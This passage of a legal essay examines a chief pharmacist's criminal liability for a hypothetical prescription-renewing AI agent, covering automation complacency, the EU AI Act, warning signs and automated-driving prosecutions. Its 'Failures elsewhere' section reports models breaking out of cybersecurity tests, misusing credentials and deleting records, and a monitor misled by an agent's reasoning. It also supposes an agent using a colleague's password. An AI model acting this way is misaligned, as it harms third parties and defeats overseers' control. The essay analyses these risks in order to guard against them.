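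These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed fields and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives employment, education and access to essential services as examples of the listed fields. Software that sets doses would probably count as a medical device, so the later date is likely to apply to the pharmacy.

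A weaker duty already applies to all deployers. The Act originally required them to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since the 2026 amendment, they only have to take measures to help their staff develop that knowledge.

None of this lowers the standard in a criminal court. Article 26(3) does not affect a deployer's other duties under national law, and the German offences of negligent killing and injury do not depend on the AI Act. A chief pharmacist who puts an untrained assistant in charge of the agent can therefore be negligent now, regardless of when the Act's duties take effect.

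Once Article 26 applies, breaching it will suggest a lack of care but will not prove it, just as Kızılırmak treats technical standards only as indicators. A supervisor's lack of training will also not count against the hospital if a trained supervisor would have approved the same prescription.

Compliance has similar limits. Kızılırmak reports the view that obeying a safety rule excludes liability only if the rule lists every necessary precaution. Article 26 does not, because it leaves the deployer to work out which measures are appropriate. Even following an exact rule may not be enough in unusual conditions. A driver who sees an obstacle on a road with a 30 km/h limit has to go slower than 30. Likewise, a hospital that has appointed a competent supervisor has to give her more help if the workload doubles.

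### How well people watch machines

The duty to monitor is based on the assumption that a person who watches a system will notice its mistakes. But people tend to watch a system less closely after it has worked well, a tendency psychologists call automation complacency. Meyer and Zurkinden (2025), in *Fahrzeugautomatisierungsstufe 3*, discuss this problem in Swiss law on cars that can drive themselves for part of a journey. They point out that the better such a system is, the more likely its users are to trust it blindly. Advertisements and product names such as "Autopilot" add to this trust.

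Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated complacency in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), which reports two experiments with 40 volunteers in all. In the first, people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system watched the gauges for faults. They noticed only about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. In the second, people only had to watch the gauges, and they did very well. So complacency may have more to do with having other work to do than with laziness.

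Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested a task closer to the pharmacy's in *Automation Bias in Electronic Prescribing*. They had 120 medical students prescribe for invented patients, using software meant to warn them of errors. In simple cases, compared with having no software, the students missed 38% fewer errors when the software warned them correctly and 33% more when it failed to warn them. They seem to have relied on the software's checking instead of their own, which helps as long as the software is right.

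Experience only partly protects reviewers from following a wrong AI suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. An expert who sees the machine's answer first is therefore a much weaker check than the same expert working alone.

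Errors were also far more common in these experiments than in the pharmacy, where the agent writes a dangerous renewal about once in a hundred days. Rare things are harder to spot. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Reading a prescription is a different task, but nothing suggests that people are better at spotting a dangerous one after reading 19,000 correct ones.

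Many coding agents in everyday use ask for permission before they change a file or run a command, unless the user has switched this off. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) that new users of its agent, Claude Code, approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. In *Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026), it reported that users approved 93% of the permission requests they received.

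A high approval rate does not prove that nobody read the requests, since most of them may have been harmless. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for beginners. They appear to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble. That is often sensible for software, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version, but it would be a poor way to supervise the dispensing of tablets, because patients may swallow them before anyone notices a mistake.

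### Scapegoats

Kızılırmak calls the resulting problem the control dilemma. A driver buys an automated car to be relieved of driving, but the law may require her to watch it as closely as if she were driving. In the pharmacy, a proper check means reading the record, the blood results and the old prescription, which takes about as long as writing the renewal. Checking all 200 renewals would take the whole 6 hours and 40 minutes, so the agent would save no time.

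If the hospital shortens the check to 15 seconds per renewal, one pharmacist can approve all 200 in 50 minutes, but he can do little more than look at the screen and click. When he approves methotrexate as a daily dose, the log will contain his name and the time. He is then the easiest person to prosecute, although he had the least influence over how the work was organised.

Kızılırmak warns that duties to monitor autonomous systems of any kind can make scapegoats of largely passive people while manufacturers escape responsibility. The maxim that nobody is obliged to do the impossible limits these duties, so a driver cannot be required to prevent failures that leave no time to react. Kızılırmak also reports the criticism that stricter monitoring duties may not make roads safer, since most accidents result from human error.

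Meyer and Zurkinden connect this to guilt, since the law may blame a person only if she could have acted otherwise. If the law allows a driver to turn her attention away from the road but expects her to step in when necessary, it expects her to recognise a danger that only an attentive person would see. They insist that blame must not fall automatically on whoever was closest to the accident, and refer to Gless's image of the human as a crumple zone, the part of a car built to absorb the impact.

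One reply is that the fault usually lies in how somebody arranged the supervision, rather than in a moment's inattention. The reviewer could hardly have stayed alert up to his 180th renewal at 15 seconds each. But the chief pharmacist had weeks to decide how many renewals he would read, how fast, and what other work he would have to do at the same time, so she could have acted otherwise. The reasoning for convicting her would be the same as for negligent undertaking, because in both cases the decisive mistake came before the failure became unavoidable.

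This reply is right in principle, but it has weaknesses.

The most obvious problem is hindsight bias, so a court has to judge the arrangement by what the chief pharmacist knew when she made it, such as the number of staff, the time per renewal and the results of earlier checks. Otherwise she would replace the reviewer as the scapegoat. She could also become the scapegoat if the hospital's management cut her staff and ordered her to have every renewal approved in 50 minutes. Prosecutors cannot charge the hospital under German criminal law, so they would have to look for the managers who gave the order. Her liability would depend on whether she objected and whether she could have stopped the agent.

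Causation is another difficulty, because even a well-organised review misses some errors, and the defence can argue that it would have missed this one too. That argument is strong for a single odd mistake but weak if the agent made the same mistake 40 times in a week, because almost any working system of checks would have caught one of them and led someone to stop the agent.

The reply does not excuse every reviewer either. A reviewer who had two minutes for each renewal but approved the whole batch unread to leave early could easily have acted otherwise. A court can tell this apart from an ordinary lapse by checking the log and how much time the hospital gave him.

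### A checking plan for the pharmacy

A feasible plan gives people few enough renewals that they have time to check each one. The numbers below, like the others in the example, are invented and based on 200 renewals a day.

| Daily task for a pharmacist | Renewals | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Renew drugs with unusual schedules by hand | 20 | 40 |
| Examine renewals that the dose check has stopped | 5 | 20 |
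| Check a random sample of the rest | 10 | 20 |
| Check planted errors mixed into the sample | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 37 | 84 |

This takes about a fifth as long as doing everything by hand. For the sample, the pharmacist should work out the dose from the doctor's order before seeing the agent's answer, because the radiologists did so badly when they saw a wrong suggestion first. She should also have no other work during those 84 minutes.

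The random sample will probably miss very rare errors. At 10 renewals a day, it covers 3,650 a year. If one renewal in 20,000 is dangerous, a year's sample has only about a one-in-six chance of including one. The dose check and the limits on the agent's task have to protect against those errors.

Sampling is much better at finding a fault that affects many patients. Suppose an update makes the agent get 5% of ordinary renewals wrong. The chance that a sample of *n* renewals contains at least one error is

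1 − 0.95^*n*

For 10 renewals this is 40%, and for 60 it is 95%. After each update, the pharmacist should therefore check 60 renewals instead of 10 and keep the tablets in the pharmacy until she has finished. That adds 100 minutes to one day every two weeks.

To test the reviewers, staff mix in about 60 planted errors a month, all for fictitious patients whom the packing machine is set to reject. If the reviewers catch 54, the chief pharmacist knows that they find roughly nine errors in ten. Planting errors also makes mistakes more frequent, which gives reviewers a reason to keep looking. Similarly, under the UN regulation that Meyer and Zurkinden describe, a car's motorway pilot must monitor whether the driver is available, and it stops the car if he ignores a takeover request for ten seconds. The pharmacy can also hold any renewal that the dose check has stopped until a pharmacist has dealt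 with it.

Every shift needs one person who may stop the agent without asking anyone. Once a month, that person should switch it off for a morning while colleagues renew the prescriptions by hand. This tests whether the switch works and whether the staff can still do the job.

Under this plan, a dangerous renewal may still pass the dose check and be left out of the sample. A pharmacist who read it might have noticed the error at once, but that alone does not make anyone careless, because the hospital had good reasons for not reading every prescription. The case would be different if the reviewers had missed half the planted errors for months and the chief pharmacist had changed nothing.

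## Warning signs that end justified reliance

Months of missed test errors would be a warning sign, which is a concrete, recognisable indication that reliance on a person or system is no longer justified. People may presume that others will do their work properly until such a sign appears, so the dentist could trust the anaesthetist until his missing equipment gave her reason to doubt him. The chief pharmacist has no such presumption about her agent and can rely only on evidence that it works, so for her a warning sign is any fact that seriously weakens that evidence.

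The chief pharmacist's trust in the agent is easier to upset than a driver's trust in other drivers, because hers rests on error statistics. If a study finds that the agent's model misreads one weekly dose in 500, she must take it into account, whereas a driver may disregard statistics on how often other people run red lights.

### What makes a sign count

A warning sign ends justified reliance only if it is concrete. The well-known fact that language models make mistakes is not enough, because a chief pharmacist already considered that when she decided to use one. A complaint that the agent doubled a patient's dose on Tuesday gives her new information. A colleague's bad feeling about the agent gives her nothing to check unless he can say what caused it.

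A careful person in the pharmacist's role must also be able to recognise the warning sign. She need not understand a software log entry that only an engineer could interpret, but she should notice if the packing machine uses a month's supply of methotrexate in a week. In Germany, it doesn't help her that she never opened the complaints mailbox, because a conscientious pharmacist would have opened it. In England, *Rose* might protect her, because the risk of death has to be obvious from what the defendant actually knew.

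Finally, the sign must concern the risk that materialised. Suppose a deployer ignores reports that her agent sends tablets to patients' old addresses, and the agent then poisons a patient whose address was correct. A court could not blame the poisoning on her carelessness about addresses. It could blame her carelessness if the agent got the addresses wrong because it was opening the wrong patients' records, since that mistake also produces wrong doses. When the reports come in, she probably doesn't know why the addresses are wrong, so she has to find out before she dismisses the reports.

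### Alerts and odd outputs

The most direct warning signs come from the system itself. Under Swiss law, according to De Snaijer, a surgeon who operates with a robot must understand its messages, be able to check whether an alert is correct, and be able to finish the operation by hand. A surgeon who ignores an alert because she does not understand it or was not paying attention is negligent. She may override an alert she considers wrong, but she must have a valid reason and document it. For example, if the bone-cutting robot CARLO issues an alert that it cannot cut in a certain way and she proceeds anyway, she must document why.

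These rules suit the pharmacy. When the dose check stops a renewal, a pharmacist could release it with a note such as "doctor raised the dose on 3 March, confirmed by phone". Someone else can verify that reason later, unlike "looks fine". Having to write a reason also makes the pharmacist look for one.

De Snaijer adds that once a robot has proved consistently reliable, a surgeon would be wiser to follow its warnings than to second-guess them, and that ignoring its directions could make her liable. This is right for a warning to stop, because holding back a renewal for an hour seldom harms anyone. It is less convincing for a direction to act, such as raising a dose, because following a wrong direction injures the patient. The pharmacist therefore has to check it like any other prescription.

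Many warning signs appear without an alert. The agent may renew a prescription for a patient who died last month, or calculate two different doses from the same record. Either error shows that something is wrong, even if no patient has received a wrong tablet. The lack of an alert is also weak evidence that the agent is working correctly. An agent that misreads a dosing interval will usually not flag the dose, because the dose is correct for the interval it read.

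In a Tennessee criminal case, a nurse missed several warning signs in a row. In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught went to a computerised medicine cabinet to fetch Versed, a sedative, for a patient awaiting a scan. Newser reports that she typed "ve" into the search function, found nothing, overrode the cabinet's safeguards and took vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. She missed pop-up warnings and, according to KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error* (2022), overlooked that Versed is a liquid and vecuronium a powder. The patient was brain-dead by the time staff discovered the mistake. Vaught later told the state's nursing board that she had become "complacent" and distracted.

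### Alarms too frequent to heed

Vaught said the hospital had encouraged nurses to use overrides because the cabinets were slow and buggy. The hospital's medication safety officer testified that the hospital had fixed the technical problems weeks earlier. If staff have to override a safeguard every day to do their work, its warnings no longer help them tell a dangerous case from an ordinary one. The powder was a better warning sign than the pop-ups because it looked different from the drug Vaught expected.

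The chief pharmacist can estimate how often an alarm is real. At the rate assumed so far, the agent writes a dangerous renewal about once in 100 days. If the dose check catches every dangerous renewal and stops 5 renewals a day, about 1 stop in 500 is real. If a more sensitive setting stops 60 a day, about 1 in 6,000 is real, and examining them all at four minutes each takes four hours a day. She should expect reviewers to start dismissing the alarms without examining them.

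A court should therefore blame how the alarm was set before it blames the reviewer who dismissed the day's 58th warning. The chief pharmacist could have had the software approve harmless changes, such as one 10-milligram tablet in place of two 5-milligram ones, and kept the alarm for large increases. But a reviewer who also dismisses an alarm that looks very different from the others is in the same position as Vaught was with the powder.

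### Counting errors

A single ordinary error is consistent with what the chief pharmacist knew when she switched the agent on, but a run of them may not be. Suppose her tests led her to expect 2 serious errors per 10,000 renewals, which is 50 days' work, and her staff find 6 in that time.

If errors are rare and independent, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. With λ errors expected, the chance of exactly *k* is e^(−λ)λ^*k*/*k*!. The chance of six or more when two are expected is one minus the chances of zero to five:

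1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2 + 4/3 + 2/3 + 4/15) ≈ 0.017

So it would happen by luck about 1.7% of the time. The table compares this with an agent whose error rate has tripled.

| Serious errors found in 50 days | Chance if 2 are expected | Chance if 6 are expected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 14% | 85% |
| 5 or more | 5% | 71% |
| 6 or more | 1.7% | 55% |

If she waits for six errors before acting, she will miss a tripled error rate in almost half of all 50-day periods. If she investigates at four, she will do so needlessly about once a year, which is a small burden. It therefore makes sense to investigate at four errors and to stop the affected renewals at six, or sooner if the investigation gives her a reason to.

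The probability that the agent is still as good as before is different from the 1.7%, because it also depends on what else she knows. Suppose the developer has just updated the model, and experience suggests that one update in ten triples the error rate. The worse version is about 13 times as likely as the unchanged one to make exactly six errors, so seeing six raises the probability that she has the worse version from 10% to about 60%. Without an update or any other change, bad luck would be a more plausible explanation.

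The more often she checks, the more likely she is to see a high count by chance. If she counts every 50 days, then in about one year in nine at least one period will have six or more errors, even though the error rate hasn't changed. The count can also be too low. If staff notice only half of all serious errors, she should expect to hear of one in 50 days, and hearing of four is about as surprising as hearing of six would be if they noticed every error. Six errors with the same drug are also a stronger warning sign than six unrelated ones, because they suggest a common cause.

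These warning signs depend on people reporting mistakes, including their own. After Vaught's conviction, the American Nurses Association warned against "criminalizing the honest reporting of mistakes", as KFF Health News reports. If pharmacists fear that admitting they approved a wrong dose could lead to prosecution, the chief pharmacist will hear of fewer errors and may conclude that the agent has improved.

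### Whether one grave error is enough

Suppose her tests and safeguards suggested at most one potentially fatal error in 100,000 renewals. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the first week's 1,400 renewals is about 1.4%, so such an error in that week would be about as surprising as six ordinary errors in 50 days. After three years and 219,000 renewals, one such error would not be surprising.

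On the statistics alone, then, a late error would not be a warning sign. But the chief pharmacist can pause part of the agent's work without proof that it has become unreliable. Handing methotrexate back to her pharmacists for a few days takes them some minutes a day, while leaving it with the agent may lead to a patient's death. A machine is also more likely than a tired pharmacist to repeat a mistake exactly, as with the unread comments field.

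One grave error should therefore be enough reason to pause the kind of renewal in which it occurred until somebody has looked for the cause, but not to give up the agent altogether, especially if the pharmacists would make more fatal errors. It should not matter whether anyone was hurt, because a daily dose of methotrexate reveals the same fault whether the dose check stopped it or a patient swallowed it.

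### Failures elsewhere

A notice from the developer is usually the easiest sign to act on. If the developer reports that version 12 confuses weekly and daily doses, a hospital running version 12 has to stop those renewals or check each one. Public reports about other people's agents are harder to act on, because the deployer has to work out whether they apply to her own agent.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told to find hidden information on a practice target and that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, from which 15 outside systems installed it, and used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked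 a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of the incidents and encouraged other AI laboratories to carry out similar reviews. The company at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that the internet was simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September. When its researchers showed Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, the model judged that 79% of it came from real systems, but during the incident it had clearly said so in only about 1% of its steps. The company concluded that the models had discounted evidence that conflicted with completing their task and had acted recklessly.

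Such behaviour may matter even to a chief pharmacist whose agent renews prescriptions and does not attack computers. Anthropic considers it unlikely in ordinary use, but also tested the models on simulated programming and data tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking the limits set for them. Mythos 5 tried to cross those limits in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The configuration error was not necessary for such behaviour either. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had given it internet access on purpose.

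The relevant feature for the pharmacy is an agent that cannot finish its task and looks for another way. If the database with the doctors' orders is down, a renewal agent might use a colleague's password or an old copy of the records. The published assessment obliges a careful deployer to ask whether that could happen in her hospital, and it helps her decide what to do:

- She should find out which model and version her agent runs on, since the versions differed so much.
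- Her staff should test whether the agent can reach systems that it is not supposed to reach, instead of trusting the configuration.
- The agent needs a way to give up. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to end its test, but the command did not work, and it went on to attack an outside system. When the researchers gave another model a permitted way to stop, it always did so within four steps of discovering that its target was gone.
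- Ordinary software has to enforce the limits. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when a reminder of its limits came just before the next step, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier.

If her agent runs on another developer's model, the report is weaker evidence, but she should still ask that developer about it. OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident a few days before Anthropic's first report. How quickly she has to react depends on how directly the failure concerns her and how widely it is known in her profession. A hospital pharmacy should read its developer's notices and warnings from medical regulators, but it does not have to follow AI research.

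Krook would go further and make users strictly liable for "common knowledge risks". Publicity is a good test of what a deployer should have known, but her liability should still depend on what she did about the risk. Under strict liability, a hospital that read the report and closed the gap would be as liable as one that ignored it.

### Work outside the operating domain

A change in circumstances can be a warning sign even when the agent works exactly as before. For example, the hospital may buy stronger tablets, open a children's ward or ask the agent to clear a backlog of messages. The agent has not made a mistake yet, but the deployer's evidence that the agent is reliable does not cover the new work. A related rule in German road traffic law requires drivers of automated cars to take over when "obvious circumstances" show that the conditions for using the system no longer exist.

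This kind of sign is often easier to recognise than an error, because somebody at the hospital made the change. But the person who buys tablets may not know that the agent's tests were based on a particular strength. The chief pharmacist should therefore tell purchasing, the laboratory and the computer department which changes they must report to her. If she does not, a court could treat a missing report as her own failure.

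### Errors that leave no sign

Suppose the agent renews a prescription for 10 milligrams of methotrexate a week at 15 milligrams. Both are ordinary doses, so the dose check accepts the renewal. The patient slowly falls ill, and her doctor blames the disease. If careful monitoring would not have revealed the error, there was no warning sign, and the chief pharmacist's reliance was still justified.

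She can argue this only if her checks could have found such errors. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems, in which another model reads what an agent did, would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because the agent's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. A pharmacy that has a second model review the first agent's explanations could therefore receive reassuring reports for months despite errors, which is another reason to show the reviewer the doctor's order instead.

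Warning signs can also be in records that nobody has read. The fourth incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, because its first search had missed a group of transcripts in which the models had internet access. It then searched some 481 million transcripts. A hospital doesn't have to read everything its agent writes, but it can easily search for events that should never happen, such as a login under a person's name or a renewal without a doctor's order. A chief pharmacist who never ran such a search could hardly claim that the sign was undetectable.

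### Suspending use under the AI Act

Article 26(5) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them according to the instructions for use. If a deployer has "reason to consider" that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, she must suspend its use. She must also inform the developer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, which supervises product safety, without undue delay. After a serious incident, she must immediately inform the developer first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

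The Act takes its definition of such a risk from EU product law, where it means a danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. Without that qualification, a hospital would have to suspend any agent with a known error rate on the first day of use. The qualification makes the duty to suspend resemble permitted risk. Expected errors at the expected rate do not trigger the duty, but six errors where two were expected, or a new kind of fatal error, probably do.

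These duties will probably not apply to the pharmacy before August 2028, and they may not apply to its present agent even then. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendment, the rules apply to systems already in use before August 2028 only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. It may become important whether replacing the underlying model every two weeks counts as a significant design change.

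Even without Article 26(5), a German criminal court can convict a chief pharmacist who kept using the agent after a clear warning. The article mainly adds a duty to tell others, which gives the developer the reports it needs to warn other hospitals.

### From careless to reckless

A warning sign can also make the offence more serious. In the leather-spray case, the managers' offence changed from negligent to intentional injury once they had discussed the reports at their special meeting and kept selling the spray.

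Suppose the chief pharmacist receives a message that the agent has turned a weekly dose into a daily one. If she overlooks it, she is at most negligent. If she reads it and lets the agent continue because she seriously trusts that the dose check will catch any repetition, she is consciously negligent, and perhaps not even that if she has good grounds for her trust. If she knows that the dose check does not cover this drug and carries on because pharmacists cost too much, she has accepted that somebody may be poisoned, which German lawyers call conditional intent.

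American law draws a similar line between negligence and recklessness. Vaught's lawyer argued that she could not have recklessly disregarded warning signs if she honestly believed she had the right drug. The jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She received three years' probation, according to WHYY's *Tennessee nurse convicted in lethal drug error sentenced to 3 years probation*. A chief pharmacist who answered an email about the methotrexate error would find Vaught's argument much harder to make.

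If she received no warning, prosecutors have little evidence of what she knew. Discussing civil copyright liability, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that a general instruction to an AI system is not evidence of specific knowledge or wilful blindness. The instruction "Renew the repeat prescriptions" does not show that she knew about methotrexate, but a dismissed alert with her name on it may.

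This seems to reward deployers who avoid finding out, though only to a limited extent in Germany. A chief pharmacist there who carelessly fails to read the complaints she receives escapes the heavier charge but can still be convicted of negligence. If she avoids the complaints deliberately, she may still face the heavier charge, because avoiding them suggests that she already suspected what they contained.

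Gross negligence manslaughter in English law has no such step, but the clarity of the sign still matters. According to the case summary *Regina v Shulman, Regina v Prentice, Regina v Adomako; Regina v Holloway*, the anaesthetist Adomako had missed "obvious signs". However, the judge in *R v. Cornish and Maidstone Tunbridge Wells Ruling 2016* recalled that the Court of Appeal had endorsed a direction that even very serious errors of judgment are "nowhere near enough" for manslaughter.

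*Medicine, Mistakes and Manslaughter* (2009) criticises English manslaughter law for covering very different kinds of fault. One anaesthetist got high on anaesthetic gases before an operation, while another injected oxygen into the wrong tube in a momentary slip. The lecture proposes requiring at least recklessness for a conviction. Under that rule, a reviewer who dismissed one alarm would be safe from a manslaughter charge, but a chief pharmacist who read three reports of the same overdose and changed nothing might not be.

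### How far reliance lapses and what restores it

A sign ends reliance only as far as it undermines the evidence for it.

| Sign | What the deployer may no longer rely on | What could restore reliance |
|---|---|---|
| The agent overlooks "once weekly" in the comments field | Its renewals of drugs with unusual schedules | A setting that makes it read the field, and tests on many such prescriptions |
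| Serious errors triple after an update | The new version | A corrected version that passes the archived cases |
| The agent gets around the dose check | The whole system | New limits that it cannot alter, followed by new tests |

In the second case, the hospital can return to the old version in the meantime. The third case is the most serious, even if every dose was correct, because the chief pharmacist justified using the agent on the assumption that it could not get past the check.

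Until the cause is known, she has to assume a wider fault. A wrong dose of methotrexate could come from the comments field, the latest update or mixed-up patient records, and mixed-up records would affect every drug. She should stop all work that any plausible cause could affect and resume parts of it as her staff rule causes out. If the risk is demonstrably limited to one drug, blocking that drug should satisfy the purpose of Article 26(5), even though the article refers to suspending "the use of that system", which on a strict reading would leave no room for a partial stop.

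Stopping the agent does not help patients who already have the wrong tablets at home. The chief pharmacist must also search earlier renewals for the same error and phone the people affected, much as the spray company had to recall its cans. Article 26(6) will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, which should make this search possible.

After an error, a deployer may rely on the agent again only once it passes tests on the kind of renewal that went wrong. Time alone is not enough, nor is an apology from the developer. The tests must cover more than the one prescription that failed, since the developer may have corrected only that case. If the error occurred once in 500 methotrexate prescriptions, the agent must complete about 1,500 without error, by the rule of three.

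The tests are more convincing if the developer can explain the cause, but it may not be able to. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, though its later models showed less of it. In a simulated version of the cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Despite the improvement, a deployer could not rely on either model to stay within its limits in that situation. But Mythos 5.1 never tried to exceed its limits in the programming and data tasks. A deployer may therefore be justified in relying on the new version for some tasks but not others, as was true of the old one.

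When the chief pharmacist restarts the paused renewals, a pharmacist should at first approve each one before the tablets leave the building. The chief pharmacist should also write down what went wrong, what has changed and which results persuaded her to restart. If the error recurs, a court will want to know why she thought it would not.

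## Prosecutions and statutes on automated driving

Much of what courts and legislatures have decided about trusting machines concerns cars. American prosecutors have charged people who relied too heavily on an automated car, and since 2017 several European countries have passed rules on when a driver may look away from the road.

How far a driver may rely on a car depends on what it can do by itself. SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving systems into levels 0 to 5. A level 2 system can steer and brake, but the driver has to watch it constantly. With a level 3 system, such as a motorway pilot, the driver can stop watching but must take over when the system signals or makes an obvious mistake. The European rules apply from level 3 up, whereas the American defendants were all supposed to be watching the road.

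### Drivers who should have been watching

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road with her bicycle. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel. According to Newsday (2023), the car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her or predicted that she would enter its path. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had disabled the automatic braking to reduce "erratic behavior" and left it to the person in the car to intervene. The authorities said Vasquez was streaming a television show and looking down. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at an Uber messaging program on her work phone.

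In 2019, a prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Prosecutors did charge Vasquez with negligent homicide, as DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reports. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Endangerment in Arizona requires recklessness but not injury, so the plea spared prosecutors from having to prove that an attentive driver would have seen Herzberg in time on a dark street.

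Vasquez could hardly argue that she was entitled to trust the car. Uber employed a test driver because nobody yet knew whether the car was safe, and the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". The federal accident investigators considered her inattention the main cause, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its oversight of its drivers. Her lawyer blamed the company for sending her out without a second employee. If he was also right about the messages, Uber had given her something to read while she was meant to be watching the road. A German prosecutor would have had good reason to investigate the managers who made these arrangements.

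The first American felony case against a driver using a partly automated car involved everyday reliance on the system rather than a test. On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad, a limousine driver, was at the wheel of a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when it left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing both people in the Civic. Krisher and Dazio (2022) report that prosecutors filed charges in October 2021 and that he at first pleaded not guilty.

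He later pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence. He could have gone to prison for more than seven years but received two years' probation, according to Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation*. Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023) reports that the court ruled on restitution the same day as a recall of more than two million Teslas, which was meant to fix the system that checks whether drivers are paying attention.

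Experts quoted in The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023) saw the charges as a warning that drivers cannot rely on such systems. The case is weaker as a legal precedent because Riad, like Vasquez, gave up his right to a trial, so no court had to decide how much trust would have been reasonable. Riad's trust would have been hard to defend anyway. A weak attention monitor may explain why a driver's mind wanders on a long straight freeway, but even a half-attentive driver would notice the car leaving the freeway at 74 mph.

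### A milder sentence in Bern

Meyer and Zurkinden report that on 30 May 2018, the regional court of Emmental-Oberaargau, in the Swiss canton of Bern, gave a Tesla driver a relatively mild sentence because he had trusted the technology too much. In their view, a driver who believes a manufacturer's promises must still follow the traffic rules, but a court may reduce the sentence if advertising led to the excessive trust.

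Trusting the car too much was what the driver did wrong, but it can also make the driver less blameworthy, depending on how that trust arose. One driver may have ignored every warning, while another believed a Tesla video's claim that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". The second driver is less to blame because the manufacturer encouraged his mistake. This argument would help a chief pharmacist less, because pharmacists are expected to check a seller's claims, and people know more about the failures of such systems now than they did in 2018.

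*Die Fahrlässigkeit im Zeitalter autonomer Fahrzeuge*, by Thommen and Matjaz, describes a crash that no criminal court dealt with. In May 2016, a driver with his Tesla on Autopilot hit a stationary van on the motorway near Winterthur. He accepted responsibility, saying that he could have reacted earlier.

### Two-thirds to the driver, one-third to Tesla

A civil jury can divide fault in a way that a criminal court cannot. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

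Insurance Journal (2026) reports that McGee settled with the victims' side, and that a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025. The company was ordered to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists Tesla's appeal as pending.

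The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three safeguards that the plaintiffs said the car lacked: blocking Autopilot on roads like this one, using a camera to check that McGee was watching, and braking for obstacles outside its lane. The Chamber replies that such features were not customary in 2019, that braking for obstacles beside the road could cause needless stops and rear-end collisions, and that McGee was overriding the system by pressing the accelerator.

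The last point is serious, because a driver who accelerates with his head below the dashboard is doing more than trusting a machine. The complaint about the type of road is the most relevant to AI agents. A developer that knows where its system works well can often stop customers from switching it on elsewhere. If a prescribing agent is meant only for adults, its developer could make it reject a six-year-old's record instead of only stating the limit in the manual.

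A criminal court would have to decide separately whether McGee and a Tesla engineer were each guilty of homicide, and it could convict both, one or neither. It could not assign two-thirds of the guilt to McGee and the rest to the engineer. Shared fault could still affect the sentence, much as excessive trust did in Bern.

### What four countries allow

In these cases, the driver had no right to look away from the road. Germany, Switzerland, France and the United Kingdom have created such a right for drivers using approved systems.

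| Country | What the driver may stop doing | What ends that freedom | Who answers instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Watching the traffic and controlling the car | A request from the system, or obvious circumstances | Nobody in particular; the general rules on negligence apply to the manufacturer's staff |
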